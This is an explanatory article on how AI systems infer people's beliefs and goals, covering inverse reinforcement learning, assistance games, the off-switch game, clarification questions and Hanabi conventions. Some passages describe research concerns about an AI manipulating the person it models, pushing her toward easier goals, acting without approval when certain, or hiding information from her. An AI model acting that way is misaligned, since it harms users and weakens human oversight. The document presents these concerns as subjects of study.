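# Machine mentalizing in AI alignment: inferring what people believe and want

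## Why an AI system would model beliefs and goals

In machine mentalizing, an AI system infers what a person believes, wants and intends. In humans, mentalizing, or theory of mind, means attributing beliefs, goals and intentions to others and using them to explain, predict or influence what they do. Machine mentalizing matters to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act in line with human values, because an assistant can serve only the goals it has worked out, and people rarely state theirs in full. Researchers have studied the problem in assistance games, where a machine helps someone whose goal it doesn't know, in the cooperative card game Hanabi, and in experiments on persuasion, where an AI system can use the same skill against the person it models.

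### From a chimpanzee to an equation

The term "theory of mind" comes from research on apes. Premack and Woodruff (1978) proposed that an individual has a theory of mind if it attributes mental states to itself and to others. They called this a theory because nobody can observe the states directly, and because inferring them makes it possible to predict behaviour. Their subject, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee named Sarah, watched videotapes of a human actor struggling with a problem, such as bananas hanging out of reach. She then chose between two photographs, one of which showed the solution. She chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials, and all three errors were on the same problem, in which the actor had to unload cement blocks from a box.

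Premack and Woodruff took this as a sign that Sarah understood what the actor wanted, but granted that the experiment could not settle this. She might have been completing a familiar sequence, or picking what she would have done herself. The same doubt applies to any machine that predicts people well.

It took about thirty years to turn the idea into a computation. A planner starts from a goal and produces actions. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) ran the planner backwards, from actions to the goal that best explains them. Sixteen people watched dots move through simple mazes and rated which of three marked goals each dot was heading for. Their ratings closely matched the calculation, even in a subtle case where the dot went around a wall that had a gap in it. People gave a lower rating to the goal straight through the gap, because a dot going there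 would have taken the shortcut.

These models made a large simplification by letting the dot see the whole maze, so its beliefs were always true. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) removed this simplification in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, and inferred beliefs, desires and perceptions together. In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) also replaced the hand-built planner with a neural network, ToMnet, trained on the behaviour of many artificial agents in small grid worlds. One part of the network compressed an agent's past behaviour into a summary of its character, another summarised its current mental state, and a third predicted its next moves. When trained on agents with limited sight, the network learned to predict what an agent would do when it held a false belief. Grid-world agents are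 much simpler than people, but Rabinowitz and colleagues already named value alignment as a use.

### Inverse reinforcement learning

Ordinary reinforcement learning begins with a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes, and searches for behaviour that scores well. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's goals, represented as a reward function, from her behaviour. To do this, it needs an assumption about how her goals lead to her actions, which *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) calls a behavioural model.

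The obvious assumption is that people always take the best action. It is too brittle, since a single slip would rule out the true goal for good. Most work therefore uses the noisily rational model, in which a person picks better actions more often:

P(action | goal) = exp(β × value of the action) ÷ the sum of exp(β × value) over all available actions

β (beta) sets how reliably the person chooses the better action. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows without limit she approaches perfect rationality. If one action is worth 1 to her and the only alternative is worth 0, she takes the better one 90% of the time when β is about 2.2. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes this model as the most popular of its kind in reward inference.

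Bayes' rule then turns the model around:

P(goal | action) = P(action | goal) × P(goal) ÷ P(action)

The prior, P(goal), is how likely the goal seemed beforehand. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) treats every piece of human feedback as an observation that updates this prior through Bayes' rule. If the person is very rational, the update effectively rules out any goal under which her choice scores lower than an option she passed over.

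### The wrong cupboard

The value of an action depends on the person's beliefs about what it will do. Suppose tea and coffee have swapped cupboards, so tea is now on the left. A woman walks into the kitchen and opens the left cupboard. She is equally likely to want either drink, and 90% of the time she opens the cupboard where she thinks her drink is.

A system that assumes she knows of the swap gives tea a probability of 0.9. Now suppose the system thinks there is an 80% chance that she missed the swap. It has four possibilities to weigh:

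| What she wants and knows | Prior | Chance of opening the left | Prior × chance | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tea, knows of the swap | 0.10 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Tea, missed the swap | 0.40 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Coffee, knows of the swap | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Coffee, missed the swap | 0.40 | 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.72 |

Coffee now gets 0.74. The woman did the same thing in both cases, but the system's conclusion reversed because its estimate of what she knew changed. The conclusion flips at a 50% chance that she missed the swap. An assistant that infers she wants tea puts out the teapot, while one that infers she wants coffee tells her where the coffee went.

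Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a system that makes this sort of inference. In one of their simulated towns, an agent takes a roundabout route past a closed noodle shop. The route suggests that the agent likes noodles if it probably thought the shop was open, but is no evidence either way if it knew the shop was closed.

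They also allowed for weakness of will. One agent ate at a doughnut shop on two outings out of three, yet their model gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the vegetarian café, because the doughnut shop was a temptation on the way. A model that didn't account for temptation inferred that the agent preferred doughnuts and had to treat the café visit as noise. The basic weakness of the noisily rational model is that it treats all mistakes as random, when many human mistakes are not. Such a model would infer that someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit wants to smoke.

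### Telling goals from errors

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that no amount of behavioural data is enough on its own to infer both a person's goals and the errors they make in pursuing them.

Suppose an observer knows exactly what a person would do in every situation. The observer must split that behaviour into a reward function R and a "planner", which turns the reward function into actions and contains all the person's biases. Any pair that reproduces the behaviour fits the evidence equally well. Every reward function belongs to at least one such pair, because a planner can ignore its input and output what the person would do.

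The usual way to resolve this kind of ambiguity is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair, and show that this preference doesn't resolve the ambiguity. A perfect maximiser of R and a perfect minimiser of −R act identically in every situation, because making −R as small as possible is the same as making R as large as possible. Their descriptions differ in length by little more than a couple of minus signs, yet they want opposite things. The same problem arises with imperfect planners. A woman who wants coffee and searches the kitchen for it sensibly behaves just like a woman who wants to avoid coffee but goes about it wrongly every time.

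Some of the simplest pairs are absurd. In one, the person wants nothing and merely acts. In another, whatever she does is by definition what she wanted, so she never makes a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann show that pairs like these come close to the minimum possible complexity, given a reasonable programming language. They also argue that the account a sensible person would endorse is more complex, because it has to specify how strong each bias is and when it operates. That claim is a conjecture, and the choice of programming language leaves some room for dispute. But the sign-flipping argument doesn't need the conjecture, and the problem it raises is serious by itself, because an assistant that gets the sign of a person's goals wrong will work against that person.

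People regularly infer one another's goals, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people must share "normative assumptions" about what humans are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They need these assumptions about human psychology because observation alone can't separate the possible explanations for what someone does. Experiments by Evans and colleagues are consistent with this. They showed people an agent that had earlier favoured the vegetarian café and then ended up at the doughnut shop, and the explanation people rated highest was that it had given in to temptation.

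The theorem shows that a machine cannot infer what people want just by looking for the simplest explanation of their behaviour. It might still succeed if it also had a reasonably good model of human psychology, whether built in or taken from another source. Human writing contains many judgements about what people wanted and what mistakes they made, so a language model has more than behaviour to learn from, though trusting those judgements is itself a normative assumption.

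It is harder to say how accurate the model of human psychology has to be. Skalse and Abate think no realistic model of human behaviour will ever be free of error, except perhaps in very narrow domains, so it matters whether a slightly wrong model yields a slightly wrong goal or a very wrong one. For the standard models, they derive exact conditions for when the error in the goal stays small. They also cite earlier experiments in which wrong models of behaviour caused large errors in the inferred reward, which shrank as the models improved.

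### What instructions and ratings leave out

People usually tell machines only a small part of what they want, so a system has to infer the rest. Street (2024), in *LLM Theory of Mind and Alignment*, gives the example of a user who asks for help filing a tax return. The user may want an adviser, a completed form or an explanation of how taxes work, and the request fits all three. Wrong guesses can do more harm once a system can act by itself. A user who complains about her boss may want help asking for clarification about a project, but an assistant that misreads her could send a resignation letter.

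Ratings have a similar gap. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training language models, people compare pairs of answers and a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer. The usual formula makes the probability of preferring one answer depend on β times the difference in reward, which is the noisily rational model with two options. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* that developers typically hold β fixed across all raters and questions. A rater who falls for a well-known fallacy then counts as much as one who doesn't. A rater with a false belief poses the same problem as the woman at the cupboard. She prefers the answer that agrees with her, so the reward model is trained as if she wanted the falsehood.

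Horter and colleagues let β vary. A language model estimates how likely each chosen answer is to reflect a cognitive bias, and the training procedure lowers β for the suspicious ones to give them less weight. When three out of four training labels favoured the biased answer, the resulting model still picked unbiased answers more often than one trained the ordinary way. The researchers simulated those labels from datasets designed to provoke bias, so the method's value with real raters is still unknown. The method is also fairly crude, because it gives a doubtful rating less weight without inferring what the rater believed or wanted. And it relies on a normative assumption about what counts as a bias, the kind of assumption Armstrong and Mindermann said somebody would have to supply.

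### Understanding as a part of cooperation

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) treats mentalizing as part of a wider programme of AI research to help individuals, human or machine, find ways to improve their joint welfare. It lists four capabilities that cooperation needs. The first is understanding, which means taking account of the consequences of actions, how others will behave, and the beliefs and preferences behind that behaviour. The paper notes that understanding these mental states is also called theory of mind. The second, communication, lets agents share what they know and intend. The third, commitment, makes promises credible. The fourth is institutions, from informal norms to legal systems, which provide rules that support the other three.

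Understanding what someone else wants can be enough to coordinate with them, without negotiation or promises. For example, two researchers are choosing between two problems. One is happy with either as long as they work together, and the other strictly prefers the first. If the easygoing researcher doesn't know this, she may pick the second, and both lose out. If she does know, she can predict her colleague's choice and match it. In other games, knowing the payoffs isn't enough because several outcomes are stable and the players still have to settle on one.

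Dafoe and colleagues doubt that people can fully state their preferences about broad matters, or are even fully conscious of them. They are therefore interested in machines that learn preferences from behaviour, including cases where the person tries to help the machine learn. They also consider forming beliefs about other people's beliefs a critical skill, and expect it to matter in games like Hanabi. But they don't assume that more of this skill is always better. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gains by defecting, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Players who know the number of rounds and reason deeply enough about each other will defect from the start, while shallower reasoners may keep cooperating.

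They warn that understanding others helps with coercion as much as with cooperation, because a coercer benefits from knowing a target's weaknesses. An agent that learns to send messages others accept as honest has also learned a skill that is useful for deception. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a related danger in an appendix. A machine that tries to maximise a person's inferred reward, and can also alter her behaviour, may score better by pushing her towards goals that are easier to satisfy.

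Dafoe and colleagues nonetheless hypothesize that large and widely shared gains in cooperative skill do more good than harm. They argue partly that coercive gains tend to cancel out when everyone makes them, much as two chess players who both train end up about where they started, while cooperative gains add up. This is plausible between rivals of similar ability, but much less so between a person and her AI assistant, because she gets no better at reading the assistant when it gets better at reading her. The dispute over manipulation is largely about that imbalance.

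## Assistance games: helping someone whose goal is unknown

In an assistance game, a person and an assistant share one reward function, but only the person knows what it is. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced the game, which is often called CIRL after the paper's title. Inverse reinforcement learning leaves open what the machine should do with the goal it infers. A robot that simply adopted the goals of a woman making her morning coffee would end up trying to get coffee for itself. In an assistance game, the robot shares her reward, so it does better by getting coffee for her.

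The game starts with a random state of the world and a random parameter θ (theta), which describes the person's goal. The person and the assistant both know in advance how likely each value of θ is, but only the person sees the actual value. In each round, both players see the state of the world, act, and see what the other did. Both then receive the same reward, which depends on the state, the two actions and θ. There is no bonus for teaching or learning, but the person has a reason to teach and the assistant has a reason to learn, because a better-informed assistant gets more reward for both of them.

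Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the assistant doesn't have to remember everything the person has done. It needs only the current state of the world and its current belief about θ, meaning a probability for each possible goal. This makes the game much easier to solve, though still hard. The proof concerns the best the two players could do if they coordinated their strategies perfectly before the game, which real people and machines can't do.

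### A reason to accept correction

An assistant that is unsure of a person's goal has a reason to let her stop it. In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let the person decide. Suppose the robot thinks its plan is equally likely to be worth 10 or −6 to her. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot lets her decide, she allows the plan if it is good and stops it if it is bad, which is worth 5 on average.

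The argument fails if the robot is certain. A robot that is sure its plan is worth 10 can only lose by waiting, because she might stop it by mistake. The person must also be reasonably competent, since in this example waiting beats acting only if she chooses wrongly less than three-eighths of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch. An assistant that underestimates an adult's judgement would act without her approval for the same reason. She can also only judge a plan she understands, so an assistant that hides information from her weakens the safeguard.

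### Two staples or one of each

The CIRL paper gives an example in which a person does better by teaching the robot than by doing what is best for her at that moment. Each paperclip is worth θ to her and each staple 1 − θ, and at the outset every θ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. She first makes two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The robot watches and then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each.

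Suppose θ = 0.49, so she likes staples slightly more. If she ignores the robot, she makes two staples, worth 2 × 0.51 = 1.02, because one of each is worth only 1. A robot that assumes she is acting alone infers that θ is below 0.5. Its average estimate of θ becomes 0.25, so it expects 90 staples to be worth 67.5 and 50 of each to be worth only 50. It makes 90 staples, which are actually worth 45.9 to her, bringing the total to 46.92.

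If she makes one of each, the robot infers that she values them equally and makes 50 of each, for a total value of 51. She gives up 0.02 on her own turn but gains 4.1 on the robot's.

Two staples followed by 90 more are worth 92(1 − θ). One of each followed by 50 of each is worth 51, whatever θ is. The two are equal at θ = 41/92, or about 0.446. By symmetry, she should make one of each whenever θ is between this value and 51/92, or about 0.554. Someone acting alone would do so only when θ is exactly 0.5.

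People should teach a learning machine, not just perform the task in front of it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that teaching also worked better in a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly drawn reward functions. An expert demonstrator went straight to the most rewarding spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. A demonstrator who also visited other rewarding areas taught it more. But a person who teaches is not behaving as the robot assumes when it interprets her actions. This does no harm in the office example, where the robot would still make 50 of each if it knew she was teaching, but in other games it matters a great deal.

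### Literal and pragmatic assistants

A literal assistant interprets a person's actions as if she were acting alone, while a pragmatic assistant assumes she chose them partly to inform it. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) compares the two in a block-building task. A person and a robot have stacked one block on another, and each will add one more, with the person going first. She wants either a squat shape, which needs both remaining blocks at the side, or a tall shape, which needs one at the side and one on top, added in either order.

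Suppose she wants the squat shape, and let b be the robot's prior belief that she does. She puts her block at the side. A literal robot calculates that someone who wanted the squat shape would certainly do this, and that someone who wanted the tall one would do it half the time. Bayes' rule gives:

belief in the squat shape = b ÷ (b + ½(1 − b)) = 2b ÷ (1 + b)

The robot's belief can't rise higher than this, because the calculation already assumes that she is perfectly rational. If b is 0.2, its belief that she wants the squat shape rises only to 1/3. It still considers the tall shape more likely, so it puts its block on top and completes that one instead. She can't avoid this by starting on top, since the squat shape has no block there. Whenever b is below 1/3, nothing she does will get her the squat shape.

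A pragmatic robot assumes the person thinks she is working with a literal robot that sometimes makes mistakes. If she wanted the tall shape, it would be slightly better for her to start on top, because that rules out the squat shape and makes a mistake less likely. So when she puts a block at the side, the robot concludes that she wants the squat shape. If she is perfectly rational, the robot becomes certain of this whatever its prior was, and it finishes the shape correctly.

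Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this works in games they call action-separable, where every goal has its own signal and signalling doesn't reduce the reward. The office-supplies game isn't action-separable, because it has three actions for infinitely many values of θ. They tested the method in simulation, without human participants. The advantage of starting on top can also be tiny. When b is below 1/3, the advantage shrinks exponentially as the imagined literal robot becomes more reliable, and real people may not notice it.

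### Which mistake is worse?

A pragmatic assistant relies on people actually teaching it. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) proved that in any game with a shared payoff, treating someone who isn't teaching as a teacher is at least as bad as taking a teacher literally. A literal assistant does at least as well with a teacher as with someone who isn't teaching. It is also the best possible partner for someone who isn't teaching, so replacing it with a pragmatic assistant can't improve the result.

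The block task shows how large the difference can be. Suppose one person in five wants the squat shape, and the robot knows this. The table gives the share of people who get the shape they want:

| | People act as if alone | People teach |
|---|---|---|
| Literal robot | 80% | 80% |
| Pragmatic robot | 60% | 100% |

The literal robot always ends up with the tall shape. The pragmatic robot fails the people who want the tall shape and happen to start at the side.

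Milli and Dragan also used data from sixty people who had moved through small grids where stepping on some colours of tile lost them points. Some played only for themselves, while others knew that a learner would watch their route. A robot then had to infer which colours were dangerous. Even with the people who were trying to teach, the literal robot did slightly better than the pragmatic one, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. One reason is that people teach inconsistently. The teaching model described only 70% of the would-be teachers better than the literal model did. In simulations, this inconsistency lowered the pragmatic robot's accuracy by about ten percentage points, which is too little to explain the result, so people must also have departed from the model in other ways.

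A more accurate model of people might not solve the problem. Milli and Dragan prove that one model can predict behaviour better than another and still be worse at inferring goals. Suppose only people with a particular goal ever take a certain action. A model that estimates the frequency of that action more accurately will predict behaviour better, but this doesn't help with inference, because the action reveals the goal however often people take it. Inference depends on the actions that people with different goals might take, and the same model may be worse at those.

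Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a pragmatic robot responds more to what the person does, however accurate its model of her is, and so gives her more control over the outcome. The table partly supports them. The literal robot fails the same fifth of people whatever they do, while everyone can get what they want from the pragmatic robot once they learn what the first block means. This is a good argument for a pragmatic assistant that someone uses every day and whose mistakes do little harm, but a poor one when a mistake in a single decision would do serious harm. It also doesn't explain why people who were already trying to teach did no better with a pragmatic robot.

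A person and an assistant could also learn a shared code by playing many rounds. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a version of the game in which the person's goal can change every round. She needs a rule for turning goals into actions, and the assistant needs a rule for responding to them. With ten possible goals and ten actions for each player, there are 10^20 pairs of rules. The paper gives efficient learning methods whose average reward is guaranteed to approach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair would have earned. It also proves that no efficient method can guarantee more unless RP and NP, two classes of problem that computer scientists believe to be different, are the same. In the paper's method, the person changes her rule rarely while the assistant adapts quickly. But the guarantee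 requires the person to follow a prescribed learning algorithm, which few real users would do, and the assistant to see the true reward after every round, which few real assistants could do.

### Building houses in Minecraft

Earlier work on assistance games dealt with fewer than twenty possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, created a game with more than 10^400 possible goals. A person and an assistant build a house in the video game Minecraft, and only the person can see the plan. Correctly placing or removing a block earns a point, and doing so incorrectly loses one.

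A standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned to build almost nothing, because most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong and doing nothing scored better. AssistanceZero separates inferring the goal from choosing actions. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next. A search procedure then uses those predictions to test sequences of actions, much as the program AlphaZero does in chess and Go.

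Simulated users needed 158 building actions on average with AssistanceZero's help, compared with 200 alone, and they finished more of the house. The assistant built about 27% of it. Laidlaw and colleagues then had real people build a house alone and with different assistants. Participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate human helpers and 4.0 for a human expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone, and they liked how it learned from corrections. When someone broke one or two misplaced blocks, it removed the other misplaced blocks. The imitation-trained assistant had only a few recorded sessions of expert help to learn from, so a shortage of data may partly explain the gap between the two systems.

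To train an assistant this way, researchers need a model of the user, and Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight. Two were trained with reinforcement learning to build houses as well as possible, one of them with added randomness to approximate the noisily rational model. Both predicted real people badly. After five minutes, they had completed at least 96% of the house, while people had completed 42%. A near-perfect builder almost always takes an efficient next step, so a model based on one assigns almost no probability to the slow, roundabout things people do. Added randomness doesn't fix this, probably because many human mistakes aren't random.

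Models that imitated recordings of people predicted individual actions best, but their small errors accumulated, and the best of them had completed only 17% of the house after five minutes. Models that combined imitation with search acted like people but still made progress. The one Laidlaw and colleagues chose had completed 44% in the same time. It predicted individual actions slightly less well than the best imitator, but models of its kind produced the best assistants overall, which fits Milli and Dragan's warning about prediction and inference. Some of the recordings showed people working with a helper, so the model could learn how much teaching people really do.

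### When a question is worth asking

Language-model assistants can ask users what they want, but they often don't ask enough. In *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP*, Dai, He and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on shopping, coding and professional work. Each conversation began with a vague request from a simulated user, such as "I need something to keep him busy" from someone who wanted a toy excavator. The assistant could ask questions before picking the intended task from 15 candidates. On average, the models succeeded 22% of the time in shopping, 28% in professional work and 32% in coding. GPT-5.4 usually made its choice within about two turns.

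These models are no longer the newest, and Dai and colleagues ran them with reasoning turned off or at its lowest setting. The more lasting finding is that the models could infer what the user wanted from good answers but didn't ask the questions that would produce them. On a small set of shopping tasks with more concrete requests, human assistants found the right product 48% of the time, compared with 36.9% for the best model and about 25% for the typical one. With only 50 human sessions, the lead over the best model could be chance. When the models guessed from the humans' conversations instead, the typical model's score rose to 49.5%.

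Each clarifying question takes the user's time, so an assistant should ask only when the answer is likely to help enough. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) treats the conversation as an assistance game in which the assistant chooses between asking and acting. Its system, REVOIR, uses a language model to list what the user might want and estimate how likely each possibility is. For each candidate question, it simulates the user's possible answers and estimates how much they would improve its next action. It asks only if the expected result, minus a penalty for the question and the answer, is better than that of acting immediately.

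Consider again the user who asks for help with her tax return. Suppose there is a 60% chance that she wants a completed form and a 40% chance that she wants an explanation. The right help is worth 1, the wrong help is worth 0, and having to answer a question reduces the value by 0.1. Acting immediately is worth 0.6 on average and asking first is worth 0.9, so the assistant should ask. But if she can correct a wrong guess, and doing so also reduces the value by only 0.1, acting first is worth 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.96 on average, so the assistant should act first. If a wrong guess does lasting damage, as when the assistant sends a resignation letter by mistake, asking is better again.

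Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on simulated household tasks, such as making breakfast for someone with unstated preferences. Given examples of other users, it satisfied 56 to 59% of the preferences, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. It also did better than an assistant that always asked. In a separate question-answering test, it was the only method that needed fewer clarifications in total, counting both questions and corrections, when users could correct it afterwards. Ordinary reasoning models tended to ask for less clarification as their reasoning effort increased. REVOIR looks only one step ahead, and all the users in these tests were simulated.

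Sometimes the user's goal is clear but she is wrong about what the assistant will do. Sikes and Sreedharan (2026), in *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, imagine a customer who tells a bank's chatbot to pay her rent. She expects it to schedule a credit card payment for the end of the month, but it pays immediately from her checking account and triggers overdraft fees. Like the woman at the cupboard, she acted on a false belief, and the chatbot could have discovered this by asking what she expected it to do. The open models they tested on planning puzzles with such mismatches asked no questions unless told to. When the models did ask, it helped considerably in some kinds of puzzle but not in all.

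Some evidence from real users also suggests that models can learn to ask better questions. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, removed details from full descriptions of images and rewarded a small language model for recovering them by questioning a simulated user. In a preregistered study, 76 people then tried to reproduce reference images over 456 sessions. They matched the images more closely with the trained model than with the untrained version, while answering fewer questions and spending less time.

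## Hanabi: cooperating with a partner whose reasons must be guessed

In the card game Hanabi, all the players know they want the same thing, unlike in an assistance game, where the assistant doesn't know what the person wants. The hard part is working out what a partner knows and why she just did what she did.

Two to five players build five stacks of cards, one for each colour, running from 1 to 5. They hold their cards facing outwards, so each player sees every hand except her own. On her turn, a player plays a card, discards one or gives a hint. To give a hint, she names a colour or a number and points out every matching card in one partner's hand. This uses one of eight shared tokens, and the team earns a token back by discarding a card or completing a stack. If a player plays a card that doesn't fit, the team loses a life, and losing the third life ends the game with a score of zero.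 Otherwise the team scores one point per card on the stacks, up to 25.

*The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) proposed the game as a test of theory of mind because it allows too few hints for players to rely on their literal content alone. Even a two-player team can give at most 29 hints, while the 25 cards it wants to play each have both a colour and a number. Players therefore have to infer more from a hint than its literal content, by asking why their partner gave it. Bard and colleagues note that beginners do this in their first game.

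### What one hint can carry

In one of Bard and colleagues' examples, a player holds a red 1, and her partner tells her only that the card is red. The partner could have used the hint token to tell someone else about a blue 1 that was ready to play. Hinting at the red card instead makes sense only if it is ready to play too, so she can play it without knowing its number.

If the players agree to name a card's colour only when the card is playable, this guess becomes a convention, a shared rule that adds to a message's literal meaning, so "red" means "this card is red and you should play it".

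Experienced players use a more advanced move called the finesse. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara take turns in that order. Cara holds a red 2, but nobody has played the red 1. The white 2 is playable. Ann tells Cara that she has a 2. Cara will assume it is the white 2 and play it, which would lose the team a life. Ben can see that the card is red and wonders why Ann would set up a mistake. The only sensible explanation is that he holds the red 1, probably as his newest card, and can play it before Cara's turn. He plays that card without any hint about it, and Cara's red 2 is then playable, so one hint token gets both cards played. Ben had to reason about what Ann expected Cara to believe, the kind of nested reasoning that Dafoe and colleagues thought Hanabi would require.

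### Codes that only copies understand

Hanabi agents usually learn through self-play, where they play with copies of themselves. Cross-play pairs an agent with others trained separately. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) reports both scores for two-player agents trained with a self-play method called SAD. These agents averaged 23.97 with copies of themselves and 2.52 with one another.

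Self-play rewards any code that both copies of an agent share, however arbitrary. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of hinting "blue" to make a partner play the leftmost card. One of Bard and colleagues' agents used colour hints to mean that the partner's fourth card was safe to discard, while another used different colours to indicate which card to play. Each code works well in self-play but not when the two agents play together. In a cooperative game, an excellent strategy can be almost worthless with a partner who uses a different one. Chess programs don't have this problem, because an optimal strategy in a two-player contest stays safe whatever the opponent does.

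*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) introduced a training method that removes some of these codes. It shuffles the colour names differently for each player during training, so "blue means leftmost" never works reliably enough to learn. This raised the cross-play score to 21.77 in Hu and colleagues' tests. But the designer has to specify which features are interchangeable, and conventions that don't depend on those features remain. Numbers aren't interchangeable, because the 1s have to be played first, and Other-Play agents consistently settled on number hints to mean "play this". With a partner that used colour hints for the same purpose, they averaged only 4.05.

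### Off-Belief Learning, level by level

Off-Belief Learning starts with no conventions and adds them in controlled steps. At level 1, an agent interprets its partner's past moves as if she had chosen them at random, but expects her to play well from now on. If she says a card is green, the agent concludes only that the card is green.

Hu and colleagues use a small game to show why that expectation matters. Alice sees whether a hidden pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which it is. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can switch on a lamp, give up 5 points to remove the barrier in front of the pet, or quit and receive 1 point.

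- Self-play agents use the lamp as a code. They score 10 with a partner who learned the same code and −10 with one who learned the opposite, which happens about half the time.
- An agent that expects Bob to guess at random even after seeing the pet has no reason to inform him, so it quits for 1 point.
- A level 1 agent knows that the lamp would mean nothing to Bob but that he will guess correctly if he sees the pet. It removes the barrier, for a total of 10 − 5 = 5 points, and this works with any partner trained the same way.

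At level 2, the agent interprets past moves as if a level 1 player had made them. A level 1 player shares useful facts and takes good opportunities, so if she passes up a move that looks good, she probably knows a reason not to make it. A level 3 agent interprets moves as if a level 2 player had made them, and so on. Each step up resembles the change from a literal assistant to a pragmatic one. Hu and colleagues prove that each level has only one solution given the level below, so agents trained separately should arrive at the same conventions.

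The table gives their average two-player scores. Clone Bot was trained to imitate people's recorded games. The SAD agents had a different network design, so their row is only roughly comparable.

| Agent | With copies | With separately trained agents | With Clone Bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
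| Level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| Level 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 | 16.54 |
| Level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

An agent can therefore get more than four-fifths of the maximum score without any conventions. Deeper reasoning adds about three points, but it doesn't help with every partner. From level 2 to level 4, the score with a partner that prefers colour hints rose from 18.74 to 21.78, while the score with one that prefers number hints fell from 15.99 to 14.46, because the higher-level agents had come to favour colour hints. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't capture people's ability to adapt to a new partner and invent conventions during a game.

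### Measuring what goes unsaid

A poor cross-play score shows that two players' conventions clash, but not how much either player relies on them. In *The Convention Gap* (September 2026), Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari propose a more direct measure. For every card played, they calculate the probability of failure from the literal content of the hints and the cards in view. The convention gap is the average of these probabilities minus the share of plays that actually failed.

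Suppose a player knows from hints that a card is red or blue and is not a 1. The red stack has reached 1 and the blue stack 3, so only a red 2 or a blue 4 can be played. She can also see one copy each of the red 2, red 3, red 4 and blue 3 in her partner's hand and the discard pile. That leaves eight possible cards: one each of the red 2, red 3, red 4, red 5, blue 2 and blue 5, and two blue 4s. Three of the eight are playable, so the predicted chance of failure is 5/8, or 62.5%. If players made many such plays and only 10% failed, the gap between the predicted and actual failure rates would be 52.5 percentage points.

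These are the results for two-player games, with gaps calculated before rounding:

| Who played the cards | Predicted failure | Actual failure | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with human partners | 31.4% | 5.3% | 26.2 |
| People with AI partners | 39.1% | 22.7% | 16.4 |
| Rule-based AIs with one another | 8.0% | 8.6% | −0.6 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 1 | 7.8% | 6.3% | 1.6 |
| Level 2 | 15.4% | 3.0% | 12.4 |
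| Level 3 | 19.1% | 2.2% | 16.9 |
| Level 4 | 22.3% | 2.5% | 19.9 |
| Level 5 | 24.1% | 2.4% | 21.7 |

The higher levels took more apparent risks than level 1 and failed less often. The human pairs came from hanab.live, a website whose community publishes and teaches conventions, so the gap would probably be smaller for casual players.

The average for people with AI partners combines very different results from three programs. Two programs took into account how the person would respond when choosing hints, and people's gaps with them were 24.1 and 20.2 points. The third gave informative hints without taking this into account, and the gap was only 6.2 points. People appeared to take similar risks with all three, but their plays failed 34.4% of the time with the third program and 14.4% and 17.6% with the others. The difference also appeared when the same people played with different programs.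 This is good evidence that an AI partner helps people more when it takes into account how they will interpret its messages. However, all three programs come from a single older study, and two of its 228 participants made more than half of the human plays.

Fukushima and colleagues prove that if the shuffle is fair and the player uses only the game record, a nonzero gap, averaged over enough games, means that the partner's choices carried information beyond their literal content. But the gap doesn't prove that the players share a convention, because a partner that tends to point at playable cards also produces one. When the researchers paired such a program with one that always plays the card it was just told about, the gap was 15.5 points, although neither program reasons about the other.

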